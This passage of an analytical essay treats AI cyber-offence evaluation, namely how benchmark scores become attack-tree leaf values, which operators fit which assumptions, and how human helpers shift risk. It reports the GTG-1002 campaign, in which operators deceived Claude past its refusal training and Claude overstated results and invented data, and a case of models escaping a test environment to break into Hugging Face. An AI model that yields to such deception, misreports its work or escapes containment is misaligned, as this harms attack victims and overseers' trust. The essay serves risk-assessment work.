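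Similarly, if model B could predict which of its two ways in would work on a given network, it would reach 0.75 with a single attempt. The maximum is right for an attacker who knows the average success rates but cannot predict which option will work on a particular network.

Detection can make trying everything worse than making one choice. Suppose that using both ways in at once halves model B's chance of staying undetected, from 0.5 to 0.25. Its root value becomes 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.094, below the 0.125 for a single way in. The result is better if the model turns to persuasion only after the software flaw has failed, and only the failed attempt raises the risk of detection:

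0.125 + (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.156

The first term covers attacks where the software flaw works, and the second covers attacks where it fails and persuasion works. The value for staying undetected depends on what happened at entry, so the analyst can't use a single number for that leaf and has to calculate the two cases separately, then add them.

### Which pairs of operators fit together

Taking the maximum at OR nodes and the minimum at AND nodes is consistent under perfect positive dependence. Each node then succeeds whenever the attempt's ability is high enough for it, so an OR node is as likely to succeed as its easiest alternative, and an AND node as its hardest required step. The root value is the exact probability that at least one route succeeds, even if the attacker can try them all. This probability is 0.10 for model A and 0.50 for model B.

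If the steps are independent, multiplying the probabilities of required steps and taking the maximum over alternatives gives the probability that the best single route succeeds. This is only a lower bound on overall success for an attacker who can fall back on other routes without lowering the chances at later steps. For model A, the best route has a probability of 0.072, and overall success has a probability of 0.0736. The difference can be far larger in a tree with many weak alternatives. With ten independent ways in, each with a probability of 0.1, the maximum is 0.1, but an attacker who tries all ten gets in 65% of the time. The worst case that Nicoletti and colleagues describe is therefore the worst case only among attackers who commit to one route.

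If the attacker can try every alternative and all the steps are independent, the right operator for required steps is the product of their success rates, and for alternatives it is one minus the product of their failure rates. Together they give the exact probability that at least one route succeeds, provided that no two branches share a leaf.

The weighted average also works with the product, since averaging model A's two route values, 0.072 and 0.016, gives the same 0.044 as the node-by-node calculation. It does not always work with the minimum. Suppose the two ways in have values of 0.9 and 0.2, the attacker is equally likely to pick either, and the one other required step has a value of 0.5. Under perfect dependence, the routes have values of 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.35. An analyst working node by node would instead average the ways in to 0.55, take the minimum with 0.5, and get 0.5.

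| OR operator | AND operator | Conditions that favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Product | The steps are close to independent, and the attacker knows its best option and has only one try |
| One minus the product of the failure rates | Product | The steps and alternatives are close to independent, and the attacker can afford to fall back without much extra risk of detection |
| Weighted average | Product | The steps are close to independent, and the attacker commits to one option with known odds |
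| Maximum | Minimum | The same factor, such as the quality of the run or the hardness of the target, decides success at every step |

An evaluator with only separate test scores will rarely know which of these conditions holds. If positive dependence is plausible and the attacker commits to its best way in, the product and the minimum give the lower and upper ends of a range. Staying undetected is the leaf most likely to break the assumption of positive dependence, because the speed and persistence that help a model at the other steps can also expose it. The evaluator could check this by recording alarms during the entry and movement tests and seeing whether successful attempts set off more of them.

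## What must be done to a test score before it can be a leaf value?

The calculations so far have treated every leaf value as the probability of completing a step. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, usually gives the share of its tasks that a model solved instead. An analyst can use that share as a leaf value only if the benchmark's tasks, conditions and number of attempts match those of the step on the tree.

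### Why the share of tasks solved is not a step probability

Suppose a model breaks into 90% of easy targets and 30% of hard ones. It would score 78% on a benchmark with four easy tasks for every hard one and 42% if the ratio were reversed, but its chance against a hard target would be 30% in both cases.

Evaluators change the mix of easy and hard tasks when they choose which tasks to use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, gives capture-the-flag results only for professional-level tasks. Irregular tested the same model on only the medium and hard tasks in its suite and measured an 80% success rate on finding and exploiting software flaws. Including the easy tasks would probably have raised that figure without changing the model's chance of success against any particular target.

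Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* rates the difficulty of each step in a test, usually from 0 to 10. A newcomer to security research could complete a step rated below 4, while a step rated 9 or higher requires top skills. These ratings can help an analyst check whether the test tasks are about as hard as the attack-tree step. But they describe difficulty for people, so they do not give a model's probability of success.

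Hints change what a score measures. CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real flaws in web applications, has one version that describes the flaw to the model and another that describes the task only in general terms. OpenAI used the second version and withheld the applications' source code, so OpenAI's score fits a leaf for finding and exploiting a flaw. A score from the first version would fit a leaf for exploiting a known flaw.

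A test score also depends on the tools and human help the model had. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) retested capture-the-flag tasks from an earlier RAND study. In that study, participants with AI chatbots from August 2025 almost never solved the harder tasks, even with eight hours. Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands on a computer, later solved every task in under an hour, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. The models had also improved, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tool.

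Many tests also lack defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) ran AI attackers on cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks. The attackers' success rates were 41–100% without defenders and 0–55% with AI defenders. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Results from such ranges cannot provide a leaf value for staying undetected, and they may overstate a model's ability to move through a network, because the model can set off alerts without penalty.

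A test may also supply a starting state that a real attacker would first have to reach. For example, AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network. If the entry test ends with an ordinary user's account but the movement test starts with an administrator's, the tree is missing a step between them. Earlier runs can also change the starting state. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on another model's progress on the same target.

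Even a success may not show the skill the evaluator meant to test. GPT-5.2-Codex was the first model to solve one of OpenAI's range scenarios, but it did so by an unintended path.

Most of these differences make the test easier than a real attack, but a small budget of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) can make it harder. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) gave ten models up to 50 million tokens per run on a capture-the-flag task, and all ten were still improving at that limit. An analyst therefore can't correct every score with the same discount.

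### How many attempts lie behind a score

Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. OpenAI used different numbers of attempts in its three cyber evaluations of GPT-5.2-Codex.

| Evaluation | Runs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag tasks | 16 per task | Pass@12 |
| CVE-Bench, 34 of its 40 tasks | 3 per task | Pass@1 |
| Cyber range scenarios | 16 per scenario | Share of scenarios with at least one success |

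If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.10, this gives:

- 1 attempt: 0.10
- 12 attempts: 1 − 0.9¹² = 0.72
- 16 attempts: 1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 0.81

Suppose a route has three independent steps, each with a true success rate of 0.10, and each of these three methods measures a different step. Multiplying the results gives 0.10 × 0.72 × 0.81 = 0.058. The probability of completing the route with one attempt at each step is 0.001, so the result is 58 times too high.

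Evaluators often estimate pass@k from a larger number of runs by calculating how often a random selection of k runs would include a success. If a model succeeds once in 16 runs, its estimated pass@12 is 0.75, because a random 12 of the 16 would include that success 75% of the time, although the model succeeded in only 6% of its runs. OpenAI describes its own figure as pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", where a rollout is one run. If this means the best 12 of the 16 runs, one success in the 16 is enough to count the task as solved, and a true rate of 0.10 would again appear as 0.81.

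An analyst cannot recover the single-attempt rate (pass@1) from a benchmark's overall pass@12. A pass@12 of 0.72 could come from a model that solves every task 10% of the time, or from one that always solves 72% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Pass@1 is 0.10 in the first case and 0.72 in the second. To distinguish these cases, the analyst needs the number of successes on each task. McFadyen and colleagues separate reach, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five runs, from reliability, the share of runs in which it solves those tasks.

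The range results lose even more information. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of 11 scenarios, or 73%, but a scenario counts as passed whether the model succeeded in one run or all 16. It also failed two scenarios that the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed. A model with a true success rate of 0.10 per run would fail all 16 runs about 19% of the time, so these failures could be due to chance.

A score of zero on a required step needs particular care because it makes the root zero under both the product and the minimum. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that observing no successes does not show that the true probability is zero, even though the estimated standard error is then also zero. After 16 independent failures, the 95% upper confidence limit for the success rate is still about 0.17.

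The right number of attempts depends on what the attacker can repeat. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) uses pass@1 where an attacker has only one chance and pass@k where the attacker can start again freely. A tree can therefore use pass@12 for one leaf and pass@1 for another if the attacker would get twelve attempts at the first step and one at the second. The paper also found that simple prompt refinement worked better than repeated attempts alone, so pass@k can understate what an attacker could achieve.

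Retries help only if the attacker can recognise a success. In the cyber tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the evaluators told each model whether it had completed the task. A real attacker can usually tell whether they have got in, but may not know whether anyone has noticed.

Other steps, such as avoiding detection on each of several machines, have to work every time. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) illustrates the difference with a system that succeeds on 70% of attempts. Such a system has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 34% chance of succeeding in all three.

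### What a usable leaf value states

A leaf value needs a description of the conditions under which it holds. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks evaluators to specify the actor, the bottleneck the model weakens, the human help still needed, and the physical constraints that remain. The next table describes model B's 0.5 for the software flaw in a similar way, using invented details.

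| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Step | Find and exploit a flaw in a web application to gain a user account |
| Target class | Small companies with unpatched software and basic monitoring |
| Starting state | The application's address, with no account and no source code |
| Attempts | One per target |
| Budget | 10 million tokens and a named set of tools |
| Human help | None after the first instruction |
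| Uncertainty | 10 successes on 20 targets; 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.73 |

Each step should start in the state where the previous step ended. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* uses attack trees for this, recording the preconditions and dependencies of each step in a longer test.

Evaluators can also express the budget in money. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) argues for measuring capability within a cost limit, because peak performance is an incomplete guide to practical use. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.2-Codex cost an average of $5.90 per success on tasks about software flaws and $32.80 on simulated network attacks. At those prices, the risk of detection would probably stop many attackers from retrying before the cost did.

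### Carrying uncertainty to the root

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many papers report pass@1 from a single run, which gives little idea of how much the result varies between runs. Even 20 runs leave considerable uncertainty. Suppose an evaluator measured each leaf in the four-leaf example with 20 independent runs and got the success rates given earlier. Model A would have succeeded 18 times with the software flaw, 16 times at movement and twice at staying undetected.

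The analyst can carry the 95% intervals up the tree with the low-and-high calculation that Nicoletti and colleagues use. With the maximum at OR nodes and the product at AND nodes, the results are:

- Model A: 0.005 to 0.30
- Model B: 0.02 to 0.39

These ranges are wide because each end is calculated as if every leaf value were wrong in the same direction. That is unlikely if the measurement errors are independent. The analyst can instead simulate the tree by drawing a plausible value for each leaf, calculating the result, and repeating this thousands of times.

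For example, the analyst could treat all success rates as equally plausible before the test, then update on the 20 runs. About 95% of the simulated values would then fall between 0.02 and 0.21 for model A's software-flaw route, and between 0.05 and 0.23 for either of model B's routes. Model B would be ahead in about 70% of the simulations, so 20 runs per leaf are not enough to rank the two models with confidence.

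Taking the maximum of measured rates also biases the result upward. Model B's two ways in both have a true rate of 0.5, but after 20 runs of each, the higher observed rate would average 0.56. With ten equally good ways in, it would average 0.67. An evaluator can avoid this by using one set of runs to choose the best option and a fresh set to measure it.

Fuzzy attack trees are a more formal way to handle uncertain leaf values. Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024), in *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis*, give each leaf a set of possible values, each with a degree of confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose one step takes 2 hours with confidence 0.4 or 3 hours with confidence 1, and the next takes 5 hours with confidence 1 or 6 hours with confidence 0.6. The total can be 8 hours in two ways:

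- 2 + 6, with confidence min(0.4, 0.6) = 0.4
- 3 + 5, with confidence min(1, 1) = 1

The total of 8 hours gets the higher of these confidences, 1. The same rule gives 7 hours a confidence of 0.4 and 9 hours a confidence of 0.6. For trees without shared leaves, the analyst can apply this rule at each node from the bottom up, using that node's operator.

Dang and colleagues also show how calculating the routes separately can cause an error. In their example, a bank robber needs 50 or 60 minutes to open a vault, plus 0 or 5 minutes to get in, depending on the route. The shortest total is therefore 50 or 60 minutes. Calculating the routes separately wrongly adds 55 as a third possibility, because it allows the vault to take 60 minutes on one route and 50 on the other. A simulation of the four-leaf tree likewise needs to use the same movement value for both routes in each draw.

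A fuzzy result does not give the probability that the root's value lies in a certain range, because a degree of confidence is not a frequency. The fuzzy method seems better suited to expert opinions, while simulation makes fuller use of counts from repeated runs.

The simulation above and the fuzzy method both treat the uncertainties in different leaves as independent. This is reasonable for chance variation between runs, but not for a flaw that all the tests share. If none of the tests included defenders, several leaf values may be too high, and more runs would not correct them. The analyst could recalculate the root under an explicit assumption about defenders. For example, halving the values for movement and staying undetected would reduce model A's root from 0.072 to 0.018 and model B's from 0.125 to 0.031.

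### Capability and risk

Even accurate leaf values would not be enough to measure risk. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that a risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate both how often it will occur and its consequences. A capability test identifies a hazard but provides only part of the evidence about frequency. Attackers must also want to use the model, which depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets, requires little expertise and helps them evade defences. The consequences depend on who adopts the model, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many more people can carry out attacks with it.

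Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain information or access. Language models can write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Another group's phishing count fell sharply when a provider of free web domains closed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck, although they acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the technology.

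The researchers also tested three models from 2024 or earlier on 100 realistic requests for help with parts of an attack. The models complied with at least 90% of the requests and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. The researchers still judged the risk moderate, because the help made existing techniques faster but did not let complete novices carry out whole attacks.

The paper considers the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so broad testing is useful as an early warning. It replies that researchers have limited resources and must set priorities. Later evidence strengthens the objection. According to Sperisen and colleagues, by April 2026 anyone able to install Claude Code could complete tasks that technical users with chatbots could not complete the year before. This weakens the paper's judgement about novices, but not the distinction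 between capability and risk.

An attack tree can address part of the critique by showing whether improving a skill would change the chance of completing the attack. If model A's value for persuasion rose from 0.2 to 0.9, its root value would stay at 0.072 under the maximum and the product, because the software flaw already provides an equally good way in.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend comparing an attacker's chances with and without AI, which a tree can also do. Suppose a human attacker has a value of 0.1 for the software flaw and 0.5 for each of the other three leaves. Working alone, the attacker has a root value of 0.125. If model A handles the software flaw and the person does the rest, the root value rises to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225. Model A adds substantially to this attacker's chances even though its own root value is only 0.072.

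The root value is still the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. At 0.072, ten attempts would produce fewer than one success on average, and a thousand would produce 72. The analyst needs separate evidence about how many attackers will try and how much damage each success would do.

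## When can one strength make up for another weakness?

Model A is good at getting into a network and moving through it but poor at staying undetected. How far its strengths can make up for that weakness depends on the attack, and the operator the analyst uses to combine the scores may not reflect this. Statisticians face a similar problem when they combine several measures of a country into one index, and their work gives a way to rank operators by how far they let a high score offset a low one.

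### Ranking the rules by compensation

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) describes how far different rules for combining scores let high scores make up for low ones. In its example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and another scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, is 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second.

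According to the OECD, high scores can fully make up for low ones under the arithmetic mean, but only partly under the geometric mean. For example, a country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 has an arithmetic mean of 6. To reach a geometric mean of 6 without improving its three low scores, it would have to raise its 21 to 1,296.

Both means belong to a family called generalised means, which *Inequality Adjustment Criteria for the Human Development Index* (2010) discusses as a way to penalise uneven results:

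M = ((x₁ʳ + … + xₙʳ) / n)^(1/r)

The exponent r sets how much a high score can make up for a low one. The table applies four members of the family to the AND node of the four-leaf example, using the maximum to score entry. The AND node's three inputs are then 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for model A, and 0.5 each for model B.

| Rule at the AND node | Exponent r | Model A | Model B | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
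| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Full: a gain of 0.1 on one step cancels a loss of 0.1 on another |
| Geometric mean | Approaches 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 | Partial: doubling one value cancels halving another |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.24 | 0.50 | Weak |
| Minimum | Falls without limit | 0.10 | 0.50 | None: only the lowest value counts |

Model A is ahead under the arithmetic mean and behind under the other three. The order reverses when r is about 0.4. An analyst who averages the scores for the required steps can therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from one who multiplies them, even if both handle the alternative ways of gaining entry correctly.

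The product allows the same trade-offs as the geometric mean, since the geometric mean of three values is the cube root of their product. The two give the same ranking when every route has the same number of steps, but only the product is a probability. If the steps are independent, a route of two steps at 0.6 succeeds 36% of the time, and a route of four steps at 0.7 succeeds 24% of the time. Their geometric means are 0.6 and 0.7, so the second route ranks higher by geometric mean even though it fails more often. This problem does not arise when comparing countries that all have the same number of indicators.

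A strength can also make up for less weakness with probabilities than with the OECD's indicators, because no leaf value can exceed 1. If model A became perfect at entry and movement, its root value under the product would rise from 0.072 to only 0.10, below model B's 0.125. Model A can match model B only by getting better at staying undetected or getting help with it.

### Real and assumed substitutes

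The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index combines health, education and income. Until 2010 it used the arithmetic mean of the three. The *Human Development Report 2010* switched to the geometric mean so that the three would no longer be perfect substitutes and poor performance in any one of them would show directly in the index.

The change led to a dispute on the website of New York University's Development Research Institute. *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* defends the new formula, explaining that under imperfect substitution, the less a country has of something, the more it benefits from an improvement in it. It adds that critics should judge the method by its principles, not by which region it makes look worse. The reply, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), agrees that perfect substitution was a dubious feature, but objects that the new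 formula substantially lowered the scores of many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa, even with the underlying data held constant.

UNDP still uses an arithmetic mean inside the education component, which combines children's expected schooling with adults' past schooling. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) says that perfect substitution "seems to be right" here, because many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are eager to enrol their children. In its worked example, Benin scores 0.578 on expected schooling and 0.213 on adults' schooling, which average 0.396. The geometric mean of that figure, health (0.628) and income (0.550) gives an HDI of 0.515. Using the geometric mean for schooling too would have given about 0.495.

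Like an attack tree, the Human Development Index can use different operators at different levels, but the grounds for choosing them differ. The UN Development Programme has to make a value judgement about how many years of schooling make up for a year of life, because no experiment can establish this. For an attack tree, an evaluator can test whether one step in the attack can replace another.

One strength can make up for another weakness at an OR node. For example, a model that gets in by persuading a person does not need to exploit a software flaw. Averaging scores at an AND node assumes that skill at getting in can similarly make up for weakness at staying undetected, but getting in more reliably does not help the intruder hide. An average would be valid at the OR node if the attacker picked a way in at random.

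The OECD says indicators can be added together only if the trade-off between any two does not depend on the values of the others. Its counterexample is from laboratory experiments in ecology, which found that several acidifying pollutants together harm plant growth far more than the sum of their separate effects. The condition also fails at an AND node. Under the product rule, raising model A's value for movement by 0.1 raises its root value by 0.09 if the model always stays undetected, but not at all if it never does.

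Giving more weight to staying undetected does not fix the average. If staying undetected has a weight of 0.8 and entry and movement have 0.1 each, a model that always succeeds at entry and movement but is always detected still scores 0.2, although it could never complete the attack. The OECD explains that weights in arithmetic and geometric means set how much of one indicator makes up for a loss in another, and do not measure how important each indicator is.

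When a strength on one indicator should not make up for a weakness on another, the OECD recommends comparing countries in pairs and counting the indicators on which each is ahead. With equal weights, the two models would tie under this method, because model A is ahead on software flaws and movement, while model B is ahead on persuasion and staying undetected. Like the simple average, this method does not account for the tree's AND/OR structure.

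Sometimes a strength really can replace a required step. A fast model might finish the attack before the defenders respond, in which case it would not need to stay undetected. The analyst can represent this by replacing that leaf with an OR node:

- root = AND(entry, movement, OR(staying undetected, finishing before a response))

If model A had a value of 0.4 for finishing in time, its root value would rise to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288, using the maximum for OR nodes and the product for AND nodes. The 0.4 would have to come from a test in which defenders respond. An average would give model A credit for its speed without such a test.

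### Which improvement matters most

An analyst can measure each leaf's influence by raising its value by 0.1, keeping the others fixed, and recalculating the root. The table uses the maximum at the OR node.

| Leaf raised by 0.1 | A, product | A, minimum | B, product | B, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Software flaw | 0.080 | 0.10 | 0.150 | 0.50 |
| Persuading a person | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.150 | 0.50 |
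| Movement | 0.081 | 0.10 | 0.150 | 0.50 |
| Staying undetected | 0.144 | 0.20 | 0.150 | 0.50 |

Model A's root score depends far more on staying undetected than on any other step. Under the product, a change in one required step changes the root by that amount multiplied by the values of the other required steps. Raising the value for staying undetected by 0.1 therefore adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072 to the root, which doubles it, while the same increase in movement adds only 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009.

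The gain in persuasion helps model A only if it can try both ways in, and even then the root value rises just from 0.0736 to 0.0744.

With the minimum, model B's root score rises only if it improves at movement, at staying undetected and at one of its ways in, because these three required steps all score 0.5. An evaluator using the minimum could therefore see model B improve at two of the three and report no progress towards the whole attack. With the product, each improvement would raise the root score.

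The meaning of a 0.1 gain depends on the leaf's starting score. Going from 0.9 to 1.0 eliminates every remaining failure, while going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds one success in every ten attempts. Because the scores for the required steps are multiplied, raising any of model A's three values by 10% raises the root by 10%. Staying undetected stands out because its score can rise the most. Google DeepMind's focus on bottlenecks follows similar reasoning.

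### Help from a person, a tool or a second model

An attacker can also avoid a model's weakness by giving that step to someone else. On the tree, the leaf becomes an OR node with two children, one for the model doing the step and one for the helper doing it. Suppose a person can keep the attack undetected with probability 0.7. Under the maximum and the product, the results are:

- Model A with help: 0.9 × 0.8 × max(0.1, 0.7) = 0.504
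- Model B with help: 0.5 × 0.5 × max(0.5, 0.7) = 0.175

Model A now ranks above model B, reversing the earlier order. Model A's root value is seven times what it was because the person removes its only serious weakness, while model B is still mediocre at entry and movement. Using the minimum also reverses the order, with model A rising to 0.7 and model B staying at 0.5.

The helper does not have to be an expert. If the scores are multiplied, the helper only has to keep the attack undetected more than about 17% of the time to put model A ahead, since 0.72 × 0.174 is just above model B's 0.125. If the lowest score is used instead, the helper would have to succeed more than half the time.

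The same person would not help model A with movement, where the model's 0.8 is already higher than 0.7. Suppose the person has a value of 0.7 on every leaf. Working alone, the person completes the attack with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. If the person works with model A and each does the steps they are better at, the probability rises to 0.504. Working with model B leaves it at 0.343, because model B is worse than the person at every step. The person is therefore more dangerous with model A than with model B, even though model A is the weaker attacker alone.

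A second model can help in the same way. If model A handles entry and movement and model B keeps the attack undetected, the root value is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, almost three times what the better model achieves alone. An evaluator who scores each model separately and reports the highest root value would miss this combination. A software tool can also help, and its leaf value measures how reliably it completes the step.

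CSIS compares the attacker's position to a partly built ladder. A state or a criminal group already has some of the rungs, such as expertise, money, access and staff, and AI can add some of the missing ones. The same model can therefore create very different levels of risk depending on whether a novice, a trained expert or a state uses it.

These calculations assume that the helper still scores 0.7 when working with the model. Someone who can hide their own work may find it harder to hide the work of a model that makes thousands of requests. If the OR operator means that the helper can take over after the model fails, the chance of success is one minus the product of the failure rates, or 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.73. This doesn't work for staying undetected, because the helper can't take over that task once the defenders have noticed the attack. A fallback makes more sense at entry, where a failed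 attempt may go unnoticed.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real partnership of this kind. In September 2025, the company detected a group it calls GTG-1002 and identifies as Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort.

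| Part of the campaign | Work done by the AI | Role of the people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped systems, with almost no guidance | Started the work |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Found flaws, then prepared and tested ways to exploit them | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| Moving through networks | Collected login credentials and tested where they worked | Authorised the use of credentials and access to especially sensitive systems |
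| Taking data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take and keep |
| Keeping records | Documented every phase | Used the records to hand work over |

In one of Anthropic's two worked examples, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, the AI worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. In both, the person contributed at most about a seventh of the combined time.

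However, the AI's share of the work cannot be used as a leaf value, because a two-minute step at an AND node can be as necessary as a four-hour one. We also cannot tell from Anthropic's figures how the AI would have done without people, because the group kept these decisions for itself. The fact that people approved the move to exploitation is not evidence that the model would have decided badly, since a state-sponsored group has its own reasons to control whom it attacks and what it steals.

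The clearest evidence of a weakness is Claude's false claims. According to Anthropic, Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The group had to check all the claimed results, and Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In this case, human checking did make up for the model's weakness. An analyst could add checking results to the tree as a required step that either the model or a person could do.

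The group had also built a software framework that divided the attack into small tasks, tracked its progress and controlled when it moved to the next phase. This framework supplied part of the planning missing from both Irregular's taxonomy and the four-leaf tree. Most of the tools it coordinated were standard open-source security programs. A test of Claude without such a framework could have underestimated what the group could do with the model.

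Working with Claude also added required steps that an attacker without a hosted AI model would not face. Claude is trained to resist taking part in attacks, so the operators had to deceive it about the purpose of the work. They also had to avoid detection by Anthropic, which eventually noticed the sustained activity and banned the accounts.

In the four-leaf example, the person with 0.7 on every leaf succeeds with probability 0.343 alone and 0.504 with model A. If the model's refusal or the developer's intervention would end the attack, the person benefits from using model A only when the chance of avoiding both is above 0.343 / 0.504 = 0.68.

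### Time and scale

Skilled people may not have time to help with every attack, but the approvals in the GTG-1002 campaign were quick. If Anthropic's two examples were typical, a person would spend 7 to 30 minutes on each target that reached both approvals, or roughly 117 to 500 hours on 1,000 such targets. A well-resourced group could manage that, though the estimate leaves out the work of building the framework.

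The limit would be tighter if an expert had to keep each attack undetected. Suppose one expert, with the earlier value of 0.7, can join ten attacks a week, and the model carries out any others alone. The table gives the expected number of successes, calculated using the maximum and the product.

| Attacks per week | Model A, with the expert on ten | Model B, with the expert on ten |
|---|---|---|
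| 10 | 5.04 | 1.75 |
| 50 | 7.92 | 6.75 |
| 100 | 11.52 | 13.00 |

Model A has the higher expected total up to 72 attacks a week, and model B has the higher total above that. The partnership is therefore the greater concern for a few valuable targets, and the better autonomous attacker for large-scale attacks. This calculation assumes that the model's own costs are low and that earlier attacks do not alert later targets.

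The need for human help may also be shrinking. Anthropic contrasts GTG-1002 with operations it had reported a few months earlier, in which people still directed the work closely. CSIS describes a later case, from July 2026, in which OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI company. People may have set the objectives, but the models completed much of the attack chain on their own, including exploiting flaws and moving between systems. As models need less help, a shortage of experts will limit fewer attacks.

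## How much does the result depend on how the tree is drawn?

Two analysts who use the same test scores and the same operators can get different root values because they drew different trees. One may draw movement through a network as a single step and the other as four. They may also disagree about whether two leaves are the same step, or about which ways into the network to include.

Some differences in how the tree is drawn don't affect the result, such as whether entry and movement have their own AND node. The result can change when an analyst adds, removes or repeats a leaf.

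### Splitting a step into smaller steps

Suppose an evaluator measures a model's success rate at one step as 0.8. A colleague divides the step into four required parts, has no separate tests for them, and gives each part the same 0.8. Multiplying the four scores gives 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, about half the measured rate, although the model has not changed. Taking the minimum still gives 0.8. For the product to equal the measured rate, each part would need a score of about 0.946, the fourth root of 0.8.

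This mistake can change a ranking. If the colleague splits movement this way in the four-leaf example, model A's root value falls from 0.072 to 0.037 and model B's from 0.125 to 0.016. Model A moves ahead only because its movement score is higher, so multiplying that score by itself reduces its root value less.

The four scores of 0.8 could also be genuine measurements. In that case, testing the whole step as well gives direct evidence about which operator to use. If the whole step also scores 0.8, the four parts must succeed and fail on the same attempts, and the minimum is the right operator. A score of 0.41 is what the evaluator would expect if the parts were independent.

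Splitting an alternative has different effects. Suppose an analyst replaces persuasion with two leaves, persuasion by message and persuasion by phone, and gives each model A's 0.2. The effect on entry depends on the OR operator:

- With the maximum, entry stays at 0.90.
- With one minus the product of the failure rates, entry rises from 0.92 to 0.94.
- With equal weights, entry falls from 0.55 to 0.43, because two of the three options are now weak.

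Splitting can also influence people who assign values by judgement. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people evaluate a fault tree for a car that fails to start. They found that adding detail had only small effects, but that people judged a branch more important when they saw it as two separate branches. An expert who sets the weights at an OR node could make the same error.

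### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics object to multiplying long chains of estimates at all. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on the explanatory site Arbital, sets out the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that anyone can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, giving each a cautious estimate and multiplying the probabilities.

His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which implies at most a 2% chance overall. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. A 50% chance at each of the last two would have given him a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%. Arbital accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in August.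 The likely error was the claim that Trump, after passing four stages, would still have at best a 50% chance at each remaining one.

The chain rule is mathematically correct, so the objection concerns the numbers people put into it. People find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds after a run of surprising successes. The earlier example of neglected networks shows how large the change can be. Model B's average success rate is 0.5 at every step, but its chance of succeeding at movement is 0.82 once it has got in, and its chance at the third step is 0.89 once it has succeeded at movement too. Multiplying the averages gave too low a result because it left out these increases.

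Arbital adds that people prefer middling probabilities. An expert who never goes above 0.9 cannot give a ten-step attack more than a 35% chance of success, however easy the steps are. A sceptic may also be tempted to add stages, and a listed stage may turn out to be unnecessary. For example, Silver's sixth stage was a contested party convention, which never took place because Trump had already won enough delegates.

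Yudkowsky concludes that people should not use the method, but Jeff Kaufman disagrees in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman answers that each of his probabilities was conditional on everything before it going right, and that he saw only one main path to revival. He concedes that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages as having really happened. He also admits that his first version had too many categories for "other" failures, which together came to 75%.

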